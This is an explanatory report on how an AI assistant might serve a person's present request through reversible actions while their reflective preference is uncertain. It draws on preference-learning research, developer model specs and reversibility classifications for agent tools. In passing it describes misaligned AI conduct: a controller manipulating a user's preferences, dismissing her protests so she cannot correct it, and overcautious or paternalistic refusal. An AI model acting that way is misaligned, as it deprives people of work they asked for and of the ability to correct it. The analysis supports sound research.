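# Using reversible actions to postpone conflicts between what people want now and what they would want on reflection

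## The conflict and the proposal for postponing it

People sometimes ask for things they would reject after more thought. An AI system acting for them then faces a conflict between what they want now and what they would want on reflection. One proposal is to postpone this conflict. The system does what the person asks, but in a reversible way, and leaves them free to reconsider and decide later which preference to follow.

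Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother and that evening tells an assistant with access to all her accounts to delete every photograph and message she has from him. She means it, but after a month, or one calm conversation, she would want most of them back. The assistant could delete the files permanently, refuse, or move them to a hidden archive from which she can restore them for ninety days. The proposal favours the archive, provided the assistant tells her what it has done.

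Her request expresses a present want, which is what a person asks for or chooses now, whatever they would think of it later. Her reflective preference is what she would want with adequate information, time and thought.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and call these revealed preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish them from two other kinds. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. An idealised preference, which corresponds to the reflective preference in this report, is typically what a person would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. All three can differ in one person. The woman says she wants to delete the pictures, but she opens them every few weeks, which reveals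 an attachment to them. Nobody, herself included, has yet observed what she would want on reflection.

None of the notions is safe to act on alone. People choose with limited time and knowledge, so a choice may reflect a mistake as easily as a want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot work out both how rational a person is and what the person prefers without making normative assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that favouring simple explanations does not help much, because the data still fit the absurd hypothesis that people act so as to frustrate their own preferences. Stated preferences are also unreliable, because people misreport what they want and the wording of a question sways their answers.

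The conditions that define a reflective preference are not neutral. Wanting one's calm and informed self to decide is itself a preference about preferences, or a meta-preference, and Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. The woman may think that she finally sees her brother clearly because she is angry. On their view, a weak meta-preference does not automatically override a strong present want, and calling a preference "reflective" does not show that it should take priority.

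Whether a person endorses a choice on reflection can also depend on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) tries to turn reflective endorsement into a formal constraint. In the paper, θ_T stands for a person's preferences at the end of a period T, and D(τ; θ_T) for the person's dissatisfaction, judged by those preferences, with the whole course of events τ. An AI's policy is admissible only if D stays below a chosen tolerance. The result depends on T, as the paper acknowledges. She may be content with the deletion the next morning but deeply regret it ten years later.

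Friends, doctors and bank clerks often face conflicts of this kind, and they can get by with imperfect ways of handling them because no single one of them usually determines the outcome. A controller is an AI capable enough to determine which of a person's preferences gets satisfied. If a controller sets out to erase the files, no forgotten backup will survive. If it decides that she should keep them, she may have no other way to get rid of them. It may also predict her later regret rather well, which weakens the usual excuse that the helper could not have known. And it may be able to end the conflict by changing what she wants (preference influence).

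### Extrapolated volition

An extrapolated preference is a reflective preference that somebody else works out on a person's behalf. The best-known plan for building an AI around such preferences is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its starting example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these options get Fred the diamond, but they differ a good deal in how much say they leave him.

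The extrapolation starts from a model of people's minds and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would then act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where these cohere. The condition about being more the people they wished they were has a large effect on the result. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself does not consider a reason for killing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

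Three quantities in the paper measure how unreliable an extrapolation is. Spread is how unpredictable it is, since the person might come to want any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. The diamond is at short distance, since Fred would agree at once. The repudiated murder is at medium distance, and a long-distance volition is one that the present person finds incomprehensible. The photographs are probably a short-distance case, since the woman may change her mind immediately if reminded that their mother's last birthday is among them.

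Acting directly on an extrapolation is risky because, as Yudkowsky notes, people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a human helper should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands. But he then imagines a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, is sharply told to stop talking, and grants the wish. He sees little moral difference between this and murder by bullet. He comments that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," so the rule for friends does not simply carry over to a controller.

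The paper instead proposes a set of restraints. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. A warning from a distant future self should carry more force than an instruction, so "don't do that" needs less agreement behind it than "do this". (Later in the paper, Yudkowsky treats his rules on how much agreement an action needs as provisional.) When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. Its task is closer to "emergency first aid" than to deciding people's futures for them.

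One of Yudkowsky's arguments depends on reversibility. He starts from humanity's collective volition rather than each individual's because a collective arrangement could later turn itself into an individual one, but a system of separate individual volitions could not turn itself into a collective one. He says he would start with individuals if the change were possible only in the other direction. This argument requires knowing which arrangement can change into the other, but not which is better.

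Yudkowsky's scheme keeps options open only where the AI's predictions fail. If the AI can foresee that people will object later, it changes the rules now. The proposal to postpone conflicts is more cautious. It keeps the person's options open even when the controller is confident about what they would decide, since the person has no good way to check that confidence.

### Two simple policies

The simplest policy is to do what the person wants now. This has the advantage that the person knows what will happen, anyone can check afterwards whether the controller did as it was told, and nobody needs a theory of what the person would think in other circumstances. But some requests can't be undone after they are carried out. Once the files are gone, the woman can't get them back if she changes her mind, and the controller may have foreseen this. The genie's customer is even worse off. A controller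 that optimises for current preferences can also make its task easier by shifting those preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn.

The rival policy is to impose the reflective preference. This works in Fred's case because he would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes. In harder cases, the controller extrapolates the preference itself, and the person cannot check how. If the woman protests, the controller can treat her protest as the sort of thing an angry person would say. Her objections then no longer correct its mistakes, and she cannot tell a wrong extrapolation from a right one that she does not yet understand. A more capable controller would make fewer mistakes, but she would be no better able to catch the ones that remain.

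Sometimes there may not even be a right extrapolation. When people change their minds because they learned something, we can call the later preference better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice and transformation, and that in those cases neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed or more rational. If the woman slowly becomes someone to whom family matters less, extrapolation can describe both versions of her but can't determine which one to serve.

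An assistant can talk to her first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that respects a person's autonomy and helps them make an informed choice, and that might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm on others out of anger. A conversation may be enough for short-distance conflicts. But if the woman hears the assistant out and repeats the order, it still has to decide what to do.

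### The proposal

The proposal consists of three clauses:

1. Serve the present want.
2. Do it through reversible actions.
3. Keep the person able to reflect and change course.

The opening clause excludes refusal that passes itself off as caution. Whatever else happens, the woman stops seeing her brother's face tonight.

A reversible action is one whose relevant effects a named party can undo within a known time and with bearable effort or expense. In the archive example, the woman can undo the action with a few clicks within ninety days. An option's window is the period during which it stays available. Undoing here means restoring the earlier state. Compensation makes up for a loss that remains, as when a cousin sends her other pictures of the same summers, and is a weaker promise than restoration.

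The last clause adds something that reversibility does not guarantee. If the assistant archives the files and then never mentions the archive, or spends the ninety days reminding her of old grievances, the files stay intact but she is very unlikely to go back for them.

The clauses can also conflict. She may want to be unable to look at the pictures again, in which case the archive does not give her what she asked for. She would then be asking for a commitment, a deliberate choice to remove or penalise one's own later options.

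Each clause resembles an idea in existing work. Environmental economists, who study decisions such as whether to flood a valley, use the concept of option value, the value of still being able to choose later. Research on low-impact AI uses an impact penalty, a term in an AI's objective that counts against actions that reduce what can still be achieved. Work on human power includes measures of how many different goals a person could still attain.

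No author seems to have stated the three clauses together as a way of postponing a conflict between preferences, so the proposal is best understood as a combination of these strands. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) comes close. It proposes an objective based on long-term human power and argues that an AI pursuing this objective would have incentives to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. However, the AI protects people's capacity to reach a wide range of possible goals without forming beliefs about what they actually want, so it never encounters a conflict between what they want now and what they would want on reflection.

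Kanwal and Tran do address that disagreement. They say that when estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, a system should prioritize preserving the person's future options over committing to an objective that may be mistaken. This is close to the last clause, but it does not require the system to serve the present want by reversible means. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) likewise examines whether an AI system keeps consequential choices open and revisable, and warns that people can still appear to have a choice after losing the conditions for making one.

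### What the proposal assumes

The proposal depends on four assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The proposal works only if the action can be undone. The archive must contain the files, and the photo service must not purge them after thirty days under its own rules. Restoring the files must also reverse the effects that matter. If the brother has meanwhile found out that she removed the pictures, restoring them does not undo that.

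Postponing the conflict helps only if the person learns something while waiting. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this, drawing on consumer and behavioural research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs or other perspectives. A stable preference can still be wrong, though. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends prompting people again once the consequences of an AI's answer are visible, so that they can reinterpret their first judgement. But delay alone can also change what people choose. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches, a pattern that Kanwal and Tran cite as preference change without any new information. If the woman learns nothing and talks to nobody for ninety days, her answer may change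 without improving.

Her judgement has to stay her own. If the controller shapes her view of her brother during the window, her verdict at the end will partly result from the controller's influence and cannot be used to tell whether the original request was a mistake.

Finally, the woman or the assistant has to return to the question before day ninety. Otherwise the archive empties on schedule, and the files are lost just as if the assistant had deleted them on the first evening.

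## Recognising that a present want and a reflective preference disagree

An AI has to notice a conflict before it can postpone it, and the usual sign is that two kinds of evidence about the same person disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example. Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from what she says will confidently infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices will infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and give in when she sees the cake.

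Suppose a woman has said she wants to give up cake, but now asks an AI to order one. If she only said it to impress people, she wants cake on reflection too, and there is no conflict to postpone. If she meant it but keeps giving in to temptation, the conflict is real. The AI therefore has to work out why her statement and her request disagree, as well as notice that they do.

### Kinds of conflict

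The easiest kind of disagreement to deal with comes from missing information. The person's request rests on a false belief, or they don't know something that would matter to them, as when Fred asks for the wrong box. Thinking harder won't help while they lack the fact. The AI can test for this by telling them the fact and seeing whether the request changes. If they repeat the request, the AI should look for another explanation or accept that the fact doesn't matter much to them.

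Anger, grief, hunger and drink can produce wants that disappear when the state passes. The evidence for such a want is mostly in the person's history, such as a request that is out of character, a recent upsetting event, and similar requests the person took back after calming down. Strong emotion by itself is weak evidence. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which people decided more consistently when they relied on emotion than when they did not. If the state is temporary, reflection usually resolves the conflict, but only after the state has passed.

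Weakness of will looks different because the person already has the facts and has thought about them. They make a plan, break it, regret it, and do the same the next week. They may also try to restrain themselves, for instance by asking a friend to hide the biscuits. More reflection does little to help because they know what they want but struggle to act on it. If an AI waits for Alice to think about cake again, she will probably give the same answer and make the same choice as before.

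Sometimes the person has simply changed their mind, and the AI's picture of them is out of date. Their recent statements and choices conflict with older ones across different moods and settings, and they can often explain why. In the first few days, this is hard to distinguish from a passing state, which fades with time. If the new preference lasts and the person endorses it on reflection, the AI should stop treating the old record as evidence of what they "really" want.

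Finally, the person may have no settled preference. Their answers shift with the wording of the question or the order of the options, and they can't say what would decide the matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can be incomplete, and that people construct them from reasons and values rather than looking them up. Reflection may well produce a preference, but a different conversation might have produced a different one, so the AI can't claim to have known the answer beforehand.

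### Combining two sources that conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not try to sort conflicts into kinds. They ask what an AI should believe when it has two conflicting estimates of a person's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person values them. Write θ* for the parameters of the true reward function, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters that the AI inferred from Alice's words and from her choices. If the two sources are independent given θ*, Bayes' rule says to multiply:

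p(θ* | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ*) · p(θ₁ | θ*) · p(θ₂ | θ*)

Each of the last two terms is a likelihood, the probability of getting that estimate if θ* were true. Multiplying them works if the AI has a correct model of how each piece of evidence arises. If one model is wrong, at least one likelihood is very small for every candidate θ*, so the calculation compares tiny numbers that mean little.

Some made-up figures show the effect. Suppose Alice might want toast, cake or neither, and the AI starts by treating these as equally likely. The likelihood of what she said is 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants neither. The likelihoods of what she chose are 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05, in the same order. Multiplying the two likelihoods for each possibility gives 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0025, and rescaling these to sum to one gives "neither" a probability of about 58%. The AI would conclude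 that Alice probably wants neither food, although both her words and her choices would be unlikely if that were true.

A better model of human biases would reduce the problem, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues think a perfect one is very hard to get. They prefer to leave open which source is right and to spread probability over a broader range of reward functions. The AI then acts while still uncertain, keeps learning, and avoids actions that would stop it from serving Alice once it knows more. It can't learn everything before it acts because, as they point out, nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how its owner wants the walls painted before baking a cake.

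The paper sets out four properties that the broader distribution should have. It assumes that a reward function gives a weight to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of cakes or the price of a ticket.

One desideratum is that the distribution should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, which guards against errors in individual weights. If the sources give the weights (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 1) must remain possible, even though neither source gives it.

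The distribution should also cover the trade-offs that lie between the two sources. Here their example is an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant encodes as a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. In other words, her statement values an hour at $9 and her bookings value it at about 11 cents. Four flights are available, and a little arithmetic shows when each would be best for her:

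| Price | Duration | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6 | 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9 | 1 hour | more than $3 |

An assistant that used only the two original estimates would never consider the middle flights. One that added them together would value an hour at exactly $1 and book the $2 flight with full confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to keep all four flights as options and check with Alice before it decides.

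Uncertainty can make the robot ask needless questions, so they also require the distribution to be informative. When both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too. If both sources have the robot wash dishes with soap, it needn't ask about soap. The strong version of this requirement applies whenever the sources agree on a single feature, even if they disagree about everything else. The weak version applies only when every mixture of the two sources' weights would produce the same behaviour. The requirement is risky because both sources may agree on something bad.

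The last desirable property is balance. The behaviours the two sources favour should come up about equally often, so that neither source wins merely because its numbers are larger.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the distribution from behaviour:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, a share b of them from an agent that pursues θ₁ and the rest from an agent that pursues θ₂.
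3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to find one reward function that accounts for the whole set.
4. Repeat, and keep the results as samples from the distribution.

The resulting behaviour is always, on average, a blend of the behaviours implied by the two sources, so following any reward function that MIRD produces is guaranteed to be no worse for Alice in expectation than following the worse of the original two. MIRD meets the balance requirement and the strong version of informativeness, but it leaves out many of the mixed reward functions. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents that pursue every mixture of the two sets of weights. It covers the mixtures and the intermediate trade-offs but meets only the weak version of informativeness.

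They tested MIRD and MIRD-IF against five simpler methods in a toy kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't reverse any of these steps. In one test, the first source gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the second gave the opposite, and both gave pasta 1. If each source's highest weight is too high, Alice may want pasta, so the agent should leave the flour alone. MIRD-IF and three of the simpler methods did so. MIRD made dough, because none of its simulated agents had ever made pasta. Dough is the right choice under the strong version of informativeness, since neither source on its own would lead to pasta, but it could be a mistake under a different desideratum. The designer has to decide how far to trust two sources when they agree.

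In another test, an AI found a conflict where there was none. One source gave cake a weight of 1, and the other gave it a weight of about 0.1, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen. Every method baked another cake except one that treated each source as the truth plus random noise. Its estimate of the weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left roughly a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent did not bake another.

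The test of balance fixed the weight on toast at 1 and varied the weight on cake from 0.01 to 0.7. The desired behaviour was to make dough and then stop. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast, although they sometimes did nothing because the inference step had put a negative weight on dough. Adding the two sources together produced toast every time.

These results come from a tiny world whose rules the agent knows completely, and the experiments didn't test whether the agent could learn Alice's preference by asking. Scaling up could also require a lot of computation, because each sample needs a full round of inference. The larger limitation here is that MIRD treats an Alice who was showing off the same way as an Alice who gives in to temptation. It justifies caution in both cases but gives the AI no way to determine whether reflection would help.

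### When behaviour misleads

Later work says more about why the sources conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the model of choice that most preference learning relies on, including the inference step in MIRD. In its simplest form, the probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The model allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If Alice takes cake nine times out of ten, it has to conclude that she values cake more. People's actual errors are systematic: they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, for example, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A designer can add known biases to the model, but this helps only with the biases on the list.

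*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models weakness of will directly. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

In their model, a person on an online platform consumes items one after another. A forward-looking self, "system 2", gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. An impulsive self, "system 1", finds each item tempting with probability p, and when it does, the person moves on to the next item without deciding to. They call p the content's moreishness. If the person visits at all, then

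expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the person wants, and the second covers the part after they have had enough. If the expected utility is negative, they stay away.

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the person consumes five items on average and gets a utility of 5. If the platform finds content that holds their interest for longer, with q = 0.875, the session grows to eight items and the utility rises to 8. If it instead finds more tempting content, with p = 0.75, the session also grows to eight items, but the utility falls to 2. The platform sees the same increase in session length in both cases. If it keeps raising p, sessions keep getting longer until p passes 5/6, when the person quits because the visits are no longer worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove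 that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the person with a utility of zero.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats what they do as what they want. A well-meaning controller that learned from clicks would make the same mistake. Based on the model, the platform can also survey people after a session to check whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down. The platform can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with how much they actually spend, since the difference reflects p. Eliminating the difference would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never visits has no regretted time either.

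All of this depends on the assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is reasonable for someone who regrets most of their evenings online, but it would be wrong for someone who thinks being swept along is the point of a good evening.

### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave. Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and also to the goals behind them and the user's long-term wellbeing. Dependence on Claude is acceptable if it is of a kind that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case they could endorse relying on Claude for it. That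 changes if they have said that they want to get better at programming. Claude can judge this example from what the person has said, without constructing a theory of their deeper self.

According to the same document, though, Claude shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way.

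OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

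Both companies reject a purely literal reading of requests, and both want the person to be able to correct the assistant's guesses. Anthropic says more explicitly that long-term wellbeing can count alongside the immediate wish, while the accounts of OpenAI's revision emphasise the person's intentions and capacity to decide more. These positions describe how the companies want their models to behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's caveat that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

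Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The job example seems fairly easy, because the person named the priority and can easily withdraw it. A harder case would be someone who praised predictable hours in spring and now wants help accepting a night job at double the pay. They may have changed their mind or be panicking about a debt. Showing them the old priority is a good start, but if they dismiss it, the assistant still doesn't know which explanation is right.

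### Two errors, and the case for asking

An AI can miss a conflict between what someone wants now and what they would want on reflection, or it can see one that isn't there. A missed conflict is hard to detect from outside because the person got what they asked for and may come back for more. Seeing a conflict that isn't there is paternalistic, because the AI treats a considered choice as a lapse. For example, an assistant might keep asking a woman whether she is upset when she has thought for years about cutting off her brother.

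Caution doesn't remove the second error, which is to see a conflict where there is none. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and Kleinberg and colleagues note that a sensible host doesn't ban chips from every party. Most requests contain no conflict. Someone who asks for a ten-minute timer, for example, almost certainly wants one. The AI should therefore have specific evidence before it suspects a conflict, and it should be able to say which kind it suspects, what it has observed, and what would show that it was wrong. "She might regret this" isn't enough, because it is true of nearly everything.

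Often the AI can ask instead of inferring. In the flight example, what Alice says conflicts with her past bookings, and analysing either further is unlikely to show which she would endorse. But the assistant could ask whether she would pay $4 more to save three hours, and her answer would rule out two of the four flights. Asking takes a few seconds and leaves the judgement with her, which matters if the assistant is wrong about what she wants.

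The answer is still a stated preference, with the usual faults, and its value depends on when and how the AI asks. Alice's answer about how much cake she wants is more reliable before the cake is on the table. A person asked while angry will report what they want at that moment. If someone has no settled preference, the wording of the question may create one, so the AI should offer the options neutrally and treat the reply as provisional. Too many questions are also a burden. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that questions should be relevant and timely, which rules out asking about wall paint in the middle of baking.

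It helps if the AI tells the person what it has noticed, because they can then explain it. Suppose the AI tells Alice, at a calm moment, that she keeps asking for toast but ordering cake. If she replies that she likes cake and only said toast to be polite, the AI should bring her cake.

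## Judging whether an action can be undone

If the woman would want her brother's photographs back after reflection, the assistant needs an action it can take tonight and she can reverse later. The assistant has to check the details of how she could reverse it, because an app's undo button, trash folder or refund policy can make an action look reversible when it isn't.

### Five questions to ask in order

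1. What has to come back? It could be the image files alone, or also their captions, the comments under them and the album they were in.
2. Who can bring it back? The answer should name someone who already has the necessary access.
3. What would it cost them in money, time, effort or embarrassment?
4. Until when can they do it?
5. Who has already seen the change or relied on it?

The order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The woman may be able to restore the files with a click but not the comments, so nobody can estimate what undoing the removal would take before deciding what has to come back. The question about other people comes last because its answer can change the conclusion drawn from the others, since restoring the files won't make her brother forget that she removed them.

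You can rarely judge from an action's name whether it can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs without saving, and reopened them with the browser's command. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three. The rule "closing a tab is reversible" would have been wrong in four of these six cases.

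The ability to undo an action can expire. Replit, whose AI agent builds software for customers, offers seven days of history for restoring a live database on its Core plan, according to its *Data recovery* page. A customer who notices a bad deletion on the eighth day can no longer use that history to reverse it.

### Three definitions of reversibility

In automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety check for AI agents on this idea. Before an agent uses a tool, POLAR searches a hand-written list of which tools undo which others. A step with a trusted exact inverse scores close to 1, a step that another action can only partly make up for scores lower, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action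 if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues call the recovery sequence a hypothesis because POLAR does not try it. Blocking actions also sometimes lowered task scores. On simulated customer-service tasks, POLAR raised the average score in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. For one of the stronger models, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

It is easy to check whether something small, such as the contents of one file, is back to how it was. But no action returns the whole world to how it was, so somebody has to decide which parts must be restored for an action to count as undone.

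Another definition measures how hard it is to go back. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as

reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning to A)

An action's reversibility can be measured as 1 divided by the direct cost, in dollars, of returning to the earlier state. If returning costs $10, the reversibility is 0.1, and if it costs $1,000, the reversibility is 0.001. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. For a national park that someone has built on, it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses leave.

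This definition allows for degrees, which makes it easier to compare two imperfect options. However, it leaves out what a person loses before undoing the action. Suppose the woman hides the photographs and her mother dies the next week. If she forgets them when she makes a slideshow for the funeral, restoring them afterwards still takes only two clicks, but it will be too late to show them at the funeral.

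Under a third definition, an action is reversible if the person can recover what she valued about the earlier state. She would probably accept a copy of an image file with a new creation date, but not a new print of a photograph without her grandmother's handwriting on the back. To apply this definition, the assistant needs some information about what she values.

### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes* (2019), Stuart Armstrong uses a thought experiment to argue that every useful definition needs this kind of knowledge. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in front of it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool on the way.

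Armstrong imagines a robot kicking a bucket that could hold ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died. The kick is the same in each case, but whether it can be reversed depends on what people care about. If they care only about having roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the kick by refilling the bucket. If they care about the exact balance of salts, reversing it takes a lot of work. If they care about the particular molecules, nobody can reverse it.

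He also rejects having the robot always walk around the bucket. Almost any action is irreversible for someone with unusual enough preferences, so a robot that avoided every such action could not do anything.

Alexander Turner objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to think about impact. He was developing attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty that discourages an AI from changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. He thought the point was to stop the AI from taking away people's power, so that they could still get it to do what they want, and that this required no theory of molecules or literal reversibility. He added that his agent would walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it would affect most of those goals. Armstrong replied that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences determine when it should.

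Victoria Krakovna, who also works on impact penalties, thought that talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point. A penalty that uses no information about human values has to treat the widow's bucket and an ordinary one alike. But she saw no reason why a penalty should do without such information, and suggested two ways to include it. In simplified form, the robot would choose the action with the highest value of

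reward − λ · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ

where lossᵢ is the damage to some possible goal i, wᵢ is the weight on that goal, and λ sets how much the whole penalty matters. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can lower λ so that the robot runs through. If the water itself matters, the designer can raise the weight on keeping it. Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 points, λ is 1, and the kick costs the goal of keeping this exact water 10 points. With a weight of 0.01 the penalty is 0.1 and the robot kicks the bucket, but with a weight of 1 the penalty is 10 and it walks around.

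Krakovna thought an AI could infer such weights partly from how people have already arranged the world. A covered bucket on a bedroom shelf, for example, probably matters to someone. Armstrong agreed with both suggestions and said that low-impact methods need some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

Another commenter, Michael Cohen, pointed out that losing a mixture that is hard to recreate would already carry a larger penalty, since the loss sets back every goal that could use the mixture. This helps in the case of the industrial bucket but not in the widow's, because her water is useless for almost every goal except hers.

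Turner's reply has a similar limit. A woman who loses the only photographs of her childhood can still work, travel, vote and give orders to her assistant, so a broad measure of her power would hardly change. His approach may prevent a controller from becoming impossible to correct, but it won't reliably protect the specific things a person would miss. Krakovna's approach can protect them if the weights are right.

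To recognise a reversible action, the assistant needs to know something about the woman's preferences, but much less than it would need to settle what she would want on reflection. It only has to know that the pictures might matter to her under one preference or the other, and it can keep them without deciding which preference should win. The proposal is therefore not circular, since its purpose is to let the assistant act before settling that question. The assistant can still fail by overlooking something she has never mentioned and nobody else would think to save.

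### Five classes for an agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, tried to turn these judgements into labels that software can check before an agent acts. Their November 2026 preprint sorts actions into five classes:

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
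| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, or destroys it beyond recovery | Never act without explicit permission |

Exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the actor can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of what the agent did may meet only the first requirement. Saving the earlier state beforehand can move some actions down to R1, but it cannot undo a disclosure.

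They applied the labels to 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. Of these, 333 were R0, 31 were R1, 18 were R2, 39 were R3 and 115 were R4. Among the 203 tools that change anything, 57% had draft labels of irreversible (R4) and only 15% of exactly restorable (R1). These figures don't show how often agents use each tool.

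Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft label for 75 of them, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and he moved 30 of them to a higher class. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions about who could perform the recovery or whether outsiders might see the change. This suggests that people often call an action restorable before checking those conditions.

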